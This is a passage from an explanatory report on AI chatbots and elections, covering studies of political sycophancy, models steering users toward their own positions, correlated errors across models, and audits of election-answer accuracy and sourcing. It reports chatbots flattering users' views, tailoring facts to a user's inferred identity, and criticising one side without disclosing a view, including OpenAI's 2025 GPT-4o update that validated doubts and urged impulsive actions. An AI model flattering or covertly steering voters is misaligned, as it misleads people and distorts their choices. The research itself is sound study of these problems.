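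Facts are therefore a cleaner test of sycophancy than recommendations. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's outlook.

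The simulated users had instructions to win the argument, and to stop once the chatbot agreed or seemed unlikely to change its position. Few people press a chatbot that hard when they ask about a ballot, so 60–90% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use. The shifting confidence is harder to excuse, because a user's values don't affect whether a vaccine is safe.

Sycophancy rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting political views the user already holds, and failing to question how the user frames a problem. Only agreeing with false claims necessarily involves a factual error.

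### How training on approval produces it

Because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, agreement earns a higher score whenever raters tend to prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) In their idealised version, training reweights every possible answer by its score *r*:

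P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) · e^(β·r)

The number β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Suppose a user is wrong about a candidate's record, and before training the model agrees with the mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If agreeing answers score one point higher, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and with β = 2 to about 65%. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, training with β = 1 lowers the rate to about 8%. The same method can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on which answers the raters prefer.

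The formula also implies that training changes little where the model was already nearly certain. With a one-point advantage and β = 1, a 1% rate of agreement rises only to about 3%, while a 50% rate rises to 73%. A model is probably less certain about a county judge than about a president, so voters may get the most sycophantic answers in the contests they know least about, though nobody seems to have tested this on candidates.

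Shapira and colleagues tested how often the scores favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict raters' preferences. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several new answers and picked the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So approval training reduces sycophancy on most factual questions but increases it on a large minority. Political questions often have no checkable answer, which gives raters less reason to prefer a correction.

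Raters can prefer answers that agree with the user whether the user is left-wing or right-wing, so their preference need not favour a party. They may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the usual tests looked good,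 and OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. This shows why user satisfaction is a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy at the time but has since added one.

### A stated opinion and an identity label

Many voters tell a chatbot that they are progressive or churchgoing, then ask their question without arguing for a position. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) compared the effect of such a label with the effect of an explicit opinion. The study tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy.

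Each dilemma came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one, a city raised its minimum wage, low-paid workers' hourly earnings rose by 20%, and 12% of small businesses reported moving to neighbouring areas. Every model commented on the news item under four conditions:

- Baseline: the news item alone.
- Identity only: the news item and a description of the user as one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.
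- Opinion only: the news item and a first-person argument for the left or the right, with nothing about who wrote it.
- Both: the description and an argument together.

Three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, acted as judges and scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers averaged the scores. The shift for a condition *c* is

ΔScore_c = Score_c − Score_baseline

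If a model's comment scores −1 at baseline and +4 when the user is a conservative, the shift is +5.

All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the user's type, even though the user had expressed no opinion on the issue. Two Chinese models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, shifted the most, by up to +9 points for right-leaning users and −7 for left-leaning ones. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the most leftward and most rightward shifts were 4.6 points apart.

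When users stated an opinion, the order of the models was nearly reversed. Llama's comments differed by 10.3 points between users who argued for the right and users who argued for the left, the largest difference of any model. Kimi's comments shifted 5.2 points in the opposite direction, leaning left when the user argued for the right. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to stated opinions was −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's much larger response to identity.

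When users both described themselves and gave an opinion, the combined shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Its average size, ignoring direction, was between 3.8 and 7.1 points depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. Part of the gap arises because adding the sizes ignores that the two influences should partly cancel out when, for example, a conservative argues for a left-wing policy. But the combined shift was also smaller than the sum for users whose opinions fitted their description, which suggests that a model has little further to move once it has inferred a user's side from one clue.

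When a user described as a committed conservative argued for the left, comments from Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved almost seven points to the right. A conservative who wants stricter rent control could likewise get an answer suited to the average conservative.

Shifts caused by the user's identity may also be harder to notice. The judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts at baseline, compared with 20% when the model had only a description of the user and 28% when the user stated an opinion. Users who have taken no position also have less reason to suspect that an answer favours one.

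These shifts are probably larger than a passing remark would produce. The descriptions were whole paragraphs, and the one Fu and colleagues print, for a group called Faith and Flag Conservatives, includes the group's views on abortion, military strength and Donald Trump. The prompt also told the model to give an opinion for a user with that background, which is close to asking it to tailor its answer. But each test was a single exchange, and a long conversation gives a model more chances to accommodate the user. On a sample of 100 comments, human ratings correlated only moderately with the judges' scores (0.63). The study covered American policy and included no version of Claude, Gemini or Grok.

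### When the model has a side of its own

An answer can also lean toward a position that the user does not share. Steering means moving the user toward the position that the model itself takes when forced to choose. In November 2026 Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured steering and sycophancy on the same questions. They put 220 contested questions to six models. Fifty concerned public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and the rest concerned moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The procedure was as follows:

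1. The researchers asked the model six times to choose between two opposing positions, and treated the one it chose more often as the model's own side.
2. In new conversations, a user said that somebody had asked them the question, that they were leaning toward one position, and that they wanted help thinking it through. Other conversations used the opposite leaning.
3. Two other models scored how strongly each reply supported either position, from −4 to +4. The researchers set the signs so that positive scores always favoured the model's own side.
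4. They combined the score for the user who leaned the model's way (s_with) with the score for the user who leaned the other way (s_against):

Own influence = (s_with + s_against) / 2

Ask influence = (s_with − s_against) / 2

If a model chooses debt cancellation when forced to pick a side, its reply might score +3 with a user who leans toward cancellation and −1 with a user who leans against it. Own influence is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and ask influence is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The replies shift two points toward each user from a midpoint that is one point toward the model's own side. A model that only followed the user would score +4 and −4, for an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that ignored the user and pushed its own side would score +4 both times, for an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

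The six models behaved in three ways on public policy. The two middle columns of scores below show the sum and the difference of the two influences.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Score when user agrees with model | Score when user disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
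| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT argued for whatever position the user took. Grok argued for its own view. On student debt, all its replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but its average reply to a user who disagreed was close to neutral. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, it must have contradicted these users on some questions and adopted their position on others.

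Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict when asked for advice. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse's advice therefore left out strong positions, while Sonnet's positions were mostly weak.

When the user asked for the best argument for a given position, all six models could set their own side aside and supply it at almost full strength, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and an own influence near zero. Anthropic's paired prompts largely test this skill rather than the advice a model gives. When the researchers rewrote the questions so that the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by about half a point on average and own influence stayed the same.

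The models rarely disclosed a view. Across all topics, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of those did not state any view as the model's own. The models criticised the user's position this way in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the option the model had picked when forced to choose, and in 16% when the user agreed. Sonnet disclosed a view most often, in 42% of its critical replies, compared with 1% for Grok.

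The study calls undisclosed steering covert, but the word fits some of these replies better than others. A user who reads that governments should not cancel student debt knows which position the reply favors, even without the words "in my view". A chatbot is more deceptive when it promises to test the user's reasoning and then finds fault with only one of the two positions, because the user can't see that the opposite position would have been treated more gently.

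In this study, a model's forced choices predicted which positions it criticised in ordinary advice, although forced choices are generally weak evidence of a model's ordinary answers, as the problems with the Political Compass showed. The study also examined the internal numbers of the three models whose weights are public. On policy questions, a simple classifier predicted Ministral's forced choice from those numbers with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost entirely. Altering the numbers to oppose the model's own side reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen but not of Muse. At full strength, the change garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a weaker version moved the replies in the same direction and kept nearly all of them readable.

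A high score for own influence is not always a fault. One of the questions was whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, and a model is right to tell every passenger to stay seated, whatever they would prefer. The policy questions are more evenly contested, but a high score on them could still partly reflect better evidence for one side.

Pradhan and colleagues tested policies, not candidates. Companies train chatbots to be wary of naming a candidate, so the influence of a model's own opinion could be weaker in an election. It could also be stronger, because the models favored their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy, and voters often ask about a candidate's honesty or conduct. The study also used only one English template for each kind of request, and the user always stated a leaning.

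### Whether less sycophancy means more steering

If a chatbot stops following its users, something else has to determine its answers, and the obvious candidate is the model's own side. For a model that always gives a full-strength verdict, the trade is exact. Suppose it follows the user on a share *f* of questions and insists on its own side on the rest. The questions on which it follows have an ask influence of 4 and an own influence of 0, and the others have the reverse. Its averages are therefore

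Ask influence = 4f, own influence = 4(1 − f)

Cutting *f*, the share of the total influence that comes from what the user asks, from 0.75 to 0.25 lowers the user's influence on the answer from 3 to 1 and raises the influence of the model's own opinion from 1 to 3. If a company trained such a model only to resist its users, the model's answers would go from mostly flattering users to mostly promoting its own opinion.

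The trade-off between sycophancy and steering holds only if every reply takes a side as strongly as possible. Sonnet and Muse scored low on both measures, so a model can become less sycophantic without steering more if it also gives weaker verdicts or none. But giving no verdict may not avoid the trade-off entirely. Sonnet's own influence on policy was 0.31, about the same as Ministral's 0.30, although Ministral reached a verdict three times out of four and Sonnet about one time in nine. A reply without a conclusion can still give one side the better arguments. Muse had no measurable influence, at 0.04, so this effect is avoidable, at least on this test.

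Abstaining also has a downside for voters. The tenant who asked about Ames and Brook wanted a match, and a balanced essay on rent caps would not give her one. The chatbot can judge which candidate fits her priorities without judging whether those priorities are wise, which removes most of the dilemma for matching. Its answer should depend heavily on the voter's values and not at all on which candidate she hopes it will name. Ask influence does not capture this difference.

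Matching candidates to a voter's stated preferences does not entirely remove the influence of the chatbot's own opinion. Suppose a voter asks for lower rents rather than for a rent cap. Ames says a cap will lower rents, while Brook says it will discourage building and raise them. The chatbot now has to judge which policy works before it can say which candidate fits her, so its own view affects the answer. It can answer conditionally, naming Ames if the cap works as he expects and Brook if it does not. It can also give its view and label it as such, but disclosure may not reduce the influence much. Pradhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about sycophancy changed people's opinion of a chatbot without reliably reducing its effect on them.

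Sarah Cen, one of the researchers who followed 12 models through the 2024 campaign, told Fortune that it could be better for a chatbot to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it. That gives users time to state what they care about, so the model should do less guessing from labels. But it also gives a sycophantic model more messages to adapt to.

### What flattering answers do to users

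The most direct political evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Some chatbots had instructions to validate the participant's view and others to question it. After talking to a validating chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. Users' impressions of bias are therefore not much help in detecting sycophancy.

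The third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only agreed or disagreed with it. One-sided facts did the most to make views more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing a chatbot's compliments would therefore leave most of the effect on political views.

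One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reader, even if every fact is true. Suppose our voter thinks Brook is equally likely to be a good or a bad mayor. She expects 80% of the facts about a good mayor to be favourable, and 40% of the facts about a bad one. Each favourable fact doubles the odds that he would be good, so three in a row raise her estimate from 50% to 89%. But if the chatbot picked those facts because she likes Brook, she would have seen three favourable ones whether he would be good or bad, and her estimate should still be 50%.

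*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and tests it with a puzzle about number sequences. People who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became, on average, 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. People shown randomly chosen sequences, by contrast, saw numbers that fitted the true rule but contradicted their expectations.

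It is doubtful that ordinary chatbots do this to political views. Rathje and colleagues instructed their validating chatbots to flatter, and Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that standard models had no effect in the same experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investments, charitable giving and support for public policies. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

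The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, though it did not push them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred flattery to open disagreement, which is compatible with this result if, as seems to be the case, people like some validation but don't want more and more of it.

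Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that users learn something from the chatbot and discount its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made users' decisions somewhat more accurate, which supports this interpretation. A vote has no correct answer, so convergence between voters is harder to interpret. Two voters with opposite leanings would also end up closer together if a chatbot steered both toward its own side. The experiment didn't test choices between candidates, and it can't rule out steering on the more subjective tasks.

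Discounting a chatbot's flattery may not fully protect users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an adviser that values both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Users who see through the flattery can correct for its predictable slant, but they still learn less because the adviser's messages depend less on the facts. Users who don't see through it mistake the flattery for information and become more polarised. The distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs diverge, such as when a voter wants Brook to win but suspects that he is not up to the job.

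## Reliance on one model and on few sources

A flattering chatbot misleads its users in different directions, because its answers lean towards what each of them already believes. But an error in the model, or in a web page it uses, may give everyone who asks the same wrong answer.

Single-source dependence means that many people's choices rest on one model, so they are all exposed to its errors. Narrow sourcing means that an answer rests on few publishers or documents. Either can occur without the other. A million voters could rely on one chatbot that draws on fifty documents per answer, while the only user of an obscure chatbot could get an answer based on a single newspaper article.

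### Why a crowd can outperform its adviser

The standard argument for keeping voters' judgments separate is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member is equally likely to be right, is right more often than wrong, and decides independently of the others and of any outside influence (Karge, 2026, *Bridging Dependence*). Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

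If an odd number *n* of voters are each right with probability *p*, then

P(majority right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right. With *p* = 0.55, the majority is right about 57% of the time for 3 voters, 84% for 101 and 99.9% for 1,001. Each voter is barely better than a coin, but their mistakes mostly cancel out. Of the 1,001, about 551 vote correctly on average, which is 50 more than the 501 they need, and chance typically moves the total by only about 16.

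Now suppose that 200 of the 1,001 vote as one adviser recommends, and that the adviser is right in 70% of elections. The other 801 cast about 441 correct votes. When the adviser is right, the correct votes total about 641, well above the 501 needed for a majority. When it is wrong, they fall about 60 short, and chance variation almost never closes that gap. So the majority is right only about 70% of the time.

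Each of the 200 followers now votes correctly 70% of the time, up from 55%, which raises the average share of correct votes from 55% to 58%. The group still does much worse than before, because when the followers are wrong, all 200 are wrong together.

The adviser becomes decisive once the independent voters can no longer produce a correct majority by themselves. If a share *s* of the electorate follows the adviser, that happens when

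s > 1 − 1/(2p)

For *p* = 0.55 the limit is about 9%, or 91 of the 1,001 voters.

| Followers | Majority right when the adviser is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No adviser | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | 98% |
| 91 | 50% | 85% |
| 150 | 1% | 70% |
| 200 | Almost never | 70% |

Karge gives an equivalent limit that also covers contests with more than two options. If independent voters choose the correct option more often than any rival by a margin Δp, the share of followers must stay below Δp/(1 + Δp), which here is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The limit falls as independent voters get closer to guessing. With two options, it is about 17% of the electorate if they are right 60% of the time, but only 2% if they are right 51% of the time.

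Dependence on this scale would be hard to notice. Karge shows that when the adviser is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is the square of the probability that each follows the adviser. If that probability is 9%, the correlation is about 0.008, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always vote alike.

### How well elections fit the theorem

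Many elections have no right answer. As Karge notes, a vote can be meant as a fair procedure or as a way to find the correct option, and the theorem applies only to the second. If Ames offers a rent cap and Brook offers lower property taxes, a tenant and a landlord can vote for different candidates without either being mistaken. But both voters also rely on beliefs that can be false, such as beliefs about whether crime has risen.

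Shared errors matter even if the only goal is to match voters with the parties closest to their views. In the German test, Gemini recommended the AfD ten percentage points more often than Atkinson and Saproza's expert model did. If a cross-section of 10% of voters had followed Gemini instead of the expert model, the AfD's share would have been one percentage point higher without anyone's opinions changing. One point can decide whether a party enters parliament. The BSW, which Gemini hardly ever recommended, missed the 5% threshold by about 10,000 votes. The Dutch chatbots had the same kind of fault, putting one of two parties first in more than half of cases. Ordinary voters make matching errors too, but their errors benefit a wider range of parties.

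The theorem also assumes that voters do better than chance. If each is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because a ballot measure has a misleading title, the majority of 1,001 independent voters is right about 0.1% of the time. If 200 of them follow the adviser from the example, the majority is right 70% of the time, so relying on one adviser helps a great deal in this case. Such reliance also does little harm if the adviser is almost never wrong. The case against dependence is therefore strongest where voters know something useful and the chatbot is good but fallible.

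Voters have never been independent either. They read the same newspapers, belong to the same parties and talk to the same relatives, so the 99.9% figure never applied to them. The effect of chatbots on the group's judgment depends on what they replace. Suppose the 200 followers start out with one newspaper that is right 70% of the time, and 100 of them switch to a chatbot that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. The majority is then right about 91% of the time, because it is usually still right when only one of the two sources is wrong. If readers of ten newspapers all switch to the same chatbot, the group's judgment gets worse. Newspaper endorsements are also public, so rivals can attack a bad one before election day, but a chatbot's mistake repeated in thousands of private conversations may go unnoticed until afterwards.

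The example assumed that all 200 followers hear the same name, although chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model names the wrong candidate 85% of the time in some race, about 30 of its 200 followers get the right name by luck, but the majority is right only about 2% of the time. About 60 followers would have to get the right name for the majority to have an even chance of being right. Random variation did little to correct Gemini's tilt in the German test either, since the party totals barely changed on a second run.

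No evidence shows that 9% of any national electorate votes as one chatbot advises. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered American voters reported using chatbots for election information. Those people use several chatbots, and most of them probably want facts rather than advice on whom to vote for. The risk is greater in contests such as judicial races, where users more often ask for help deciding and the other voters may be choosing almost at random.

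### How alike different models are

Dividing voters among several chatbots helps only if the chatbots make different mistakes. In the example with two equally accurate advisers, both are wrong in 9% of elections if their errors are independent. If both were wrong in 25% of elections, the majority would be right only about 75% of the time instead of 91%.

Tests on questions with known answers suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those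 from different companies. If that pattern continues, voters who switch to more accurate chatbots may also be switching to ones whose errors are more alike.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models share errors, since some wrong answers tempt people as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and it attributes much of this overlap to such answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have had no way to tell which one.

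When every model gets a question wrong, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more convincing. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If the models' errors were independent, this would almost never happen, and even a calculation that allowed for the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures.

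A voter who asks three chatbots and gets the same name from each will naturally feel reassured. How much reassurance is justified can be worked out from Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If *K* independent advisers, each right with probability *p*, all agree on a question with two possible answers, the probability that they are right is

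1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they all give has a 93% chance of being right. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 70%, and a voter who sees three matching replies can't tell which case applies. Independent advisers should disagree quite often. Twenty of them, each right 90% of the time, would all give the correct answer only about 12% of the time. Long runs of agreement among chatbots are therefore a reason to suspect shared errors, unless the questions are easy.

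It is less clear how similar models are when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the meaning of models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also found that different models gave similar answers, in a study of 23 models and 13 languages.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, because any two replies to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Even when two replies to the same request expressed different ideas, 20–32% of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. However, the 71–82% figures greatly exaggerate how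 often two chatbots would give a voter the same advice.

The most relevant political test is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), which gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were in a narrow region to the left of parliament's average. The 19 leading models agreed with one another more than members of the same party did, with scores of 92.3% and 88.6%. The formula for these scores penalises small gaps between answers very little. The scores correspond to typical gaps of about 28 and 34 points on a scale where "yes" and "rather yes" are 25 points apart, which is not a large difference.

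The models were much less alike when Barmettler gave nine of them official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked how they would vote. Gemini refused almost every time. Grok voted yes on only 3 proposals and Mistral's model on only 8, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. No other model leaned so clearly towards yes or no. Agreement with the Swiss electorate ranged from 60% of votes for Grok to 98% for GPT-5.4, though some models' training data may have included the results. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the proposals.

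Chatbots from different companies seem to share many factual errors and a general political leaning, but they can still disagree about a particular decision. A voter who asks a second chatbot about a ballot measure may well learn something if its answer differs, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both chatbots may share the same error or leaning.

### Accuracy and sources in election answers

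Chatbots can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same documents. In ISD's test before the 2026 midterms, five of six models gave the wrong deadline for Arizona voters to fix a signature that officials could not match. They gave it as five business days after election day, but a temporary law had changed the limit to five calendar days. A voter who relied on the old rule could have turned up on 10 November, two days late.

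No model did very well on Arizona, and ISD suspects that up-to-date information on the state was hard to find online. In Ohio and North Carolina, the best model gave complete and accurate answers more than 80% of the time and the worst 30% or less, so switching chatbots could have helped a great deal. When chatbots fail because a page is missing or outdated, most alternatives will fail too, and anyone who publishes false content to fill the gap could reach the users of several chatbots at once.

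Three audits published in 2026 measured accuracy and sourcing more broadly. One is the ISD audit. The others are *AI and Elections*, by the American pro-democracy organisation States United, and *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta.

| | ISD | States United | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Six models | ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok |
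| Answers | 2,400, half in Spanish | 497 in autumn 2025, 402 in early 2026 | 12,542 |
| Questions | Voting rules in ten states, and disputed claims | Registration, dates, polling places, candidates | News, politics, economics and consumer topics |
| Grading | Analysts, with help from a model | Researchers | AI judges built with experts' input |
| Answers with errors | On voting rules, 12% in English and 18% in Spanish | 7–8% in the first round, none in the second | About 30% overall, nearly 36% on elections |

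The error rates vary so much mainly because the tasks differed. States United asked basic questions, such as when the primary is. ISD chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, which makes outdated answers more likely. Forum AI asked about fast-moving news and counted any wrong date, number or attribution as an error. Its AI judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, so its error rate could be too high or too low.

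States United's fall to zero errors is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The second round covered only three of the first round's six states and asked more types of question, so the two are not directly comparable. During the second round, Google also replaced many of its written summaries with bare lists of links, and at least 79 of the 402 answers had no text that could be wrong.

Accurate answers can still be incomplete. In States United's second round, ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete 88.9% of the time, and the list in Google's written summaries was incomplete 44.4% of the time. The worst case was Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others were still filing. Such omissions matter more for advice than for general information, because a chatbot cannot match voters to a candidate missing from its list.

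In ISD's test of six models, 71% of English answers about voting rules were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. About two-thirds of that gap came from answers that were incomplete or unclear rather than wrong. Only 42% of Spanish answers about whether people could vote by mail were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. GPT-5.5 scored 7 points lower in Spanish than in English, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark each scored more than 20 points lower. ISD asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through programming interfaces, so small differences between models mean little. All six usually rejected false claims about elections, with rates of 91% in English and 89% in Spanish.

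Narrow sourcing did not make answers about voting rules worse. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the most accurate models in ISD's test, at 89% and 84% in English. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites, while Gemini gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sites. For a registration deadline, one page from the office that sets it is enough. A lack of citations was a much clearer warning sign, because only a third of the answers without them were complete.

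A long list of links can also hide how few publishers an answer relies on. States United found that Wikipedia made up 12.3% of the 3,481 links in its second round, and that ChatGPT averaged 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer about candidates for governor. Those answers almost never linked to the state's own election site. Several pages from one encyclopedia are not independent checks on each other, and Wikipedia's lists of candidates can lag behind official filings.

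Relying on one publisher is more harmful when the question is contested. In an example from Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, ChatGPT used only Al Jazeera's reporting to explain why the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Even if that reporting was accurate, a reader would have learned little about how other outlets explained the decision. In the NewsBench audit, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, such as China's Global Times. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online seller of firearms supplies, on what liberals think about gun regulations.

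A model can misread good sources and give a wrong answer. Claude had the highest average source quality in Forum AI's audit, yet 41% of its answers contained an error, compared with 9% for ChatGPT. In one answer, it attributed quotations about campaign strategy to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A user would have had to open the NPR link to discover the mistake.

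Forum AI rated 90% of answers about the midterms as flawed, but an answer could fail for a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source, so a flawed answer was not necessarily false. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

### How memory changes the sources

All three audits mostly tested chatbots that knew nothing about the user. Hagar tested what happens when a chatbot has a memory, using the TRACE framework (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments). TRACE lets a researcher change one part of the software around a model while keeping the rest the same.

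The experiment used five questions about the 2026 midterms, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, Hagar prepared ten search results: three articles from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. Every model saw the same ten results, and Hagar shuffled their order between repetitions. Three OpenAI models and three Claude models answered each question ten times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. The model had no memory in one condition, and in the other nine it received a short note about the user just before the question, with no instructions on how to use it.

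A note that the user liked to read a particular publisher had the strongest effect. It made that publisher 33 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited if the publisher was left-leaning or centrist, and 39 points more likely if it was right-leaning. A note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on the note's content.

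The change affected the two companies' models differently. Without memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a favourite publisher was usually cited already and mostly just moved up the list. The OpenAI models cited about three, and a favourite often replaced another source. GPT-6 Astra went from citing right-leaning favourites in 24% of answers to citing them in 78%. With so few citations, this could noticeably narrow what a user sees.

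Following a stated preference is sometimes reasonable, since someone who trusts a newspaper may be glad to see it first and more likely to open the link. But a remark about enjoying a paper's recipes or sports coverage could produce the same short note, and the user might not expect that remark to affect an answer about the Senate months later.

Political notes had smaller effects. A note that the user was a Republican moved the first three citations to the right, roughly as if a right-leaning source had replaced a left-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat moved them slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant. This may be because the models' citations already leaned left without any memory. Notes that the user was a professor or a real estate broker, occupations with strong party leanings in the United States, made no clear difference.

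The most worrying result came from a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the midterms' integrity. With this note, the six models together cited the false or conspiratorial article 6.3 percentage points more often. Nearly all the clear evidence of an increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article under any condition. A model can cite an article while correcting it, so the increase does not mean that Opus endorsed the claims.

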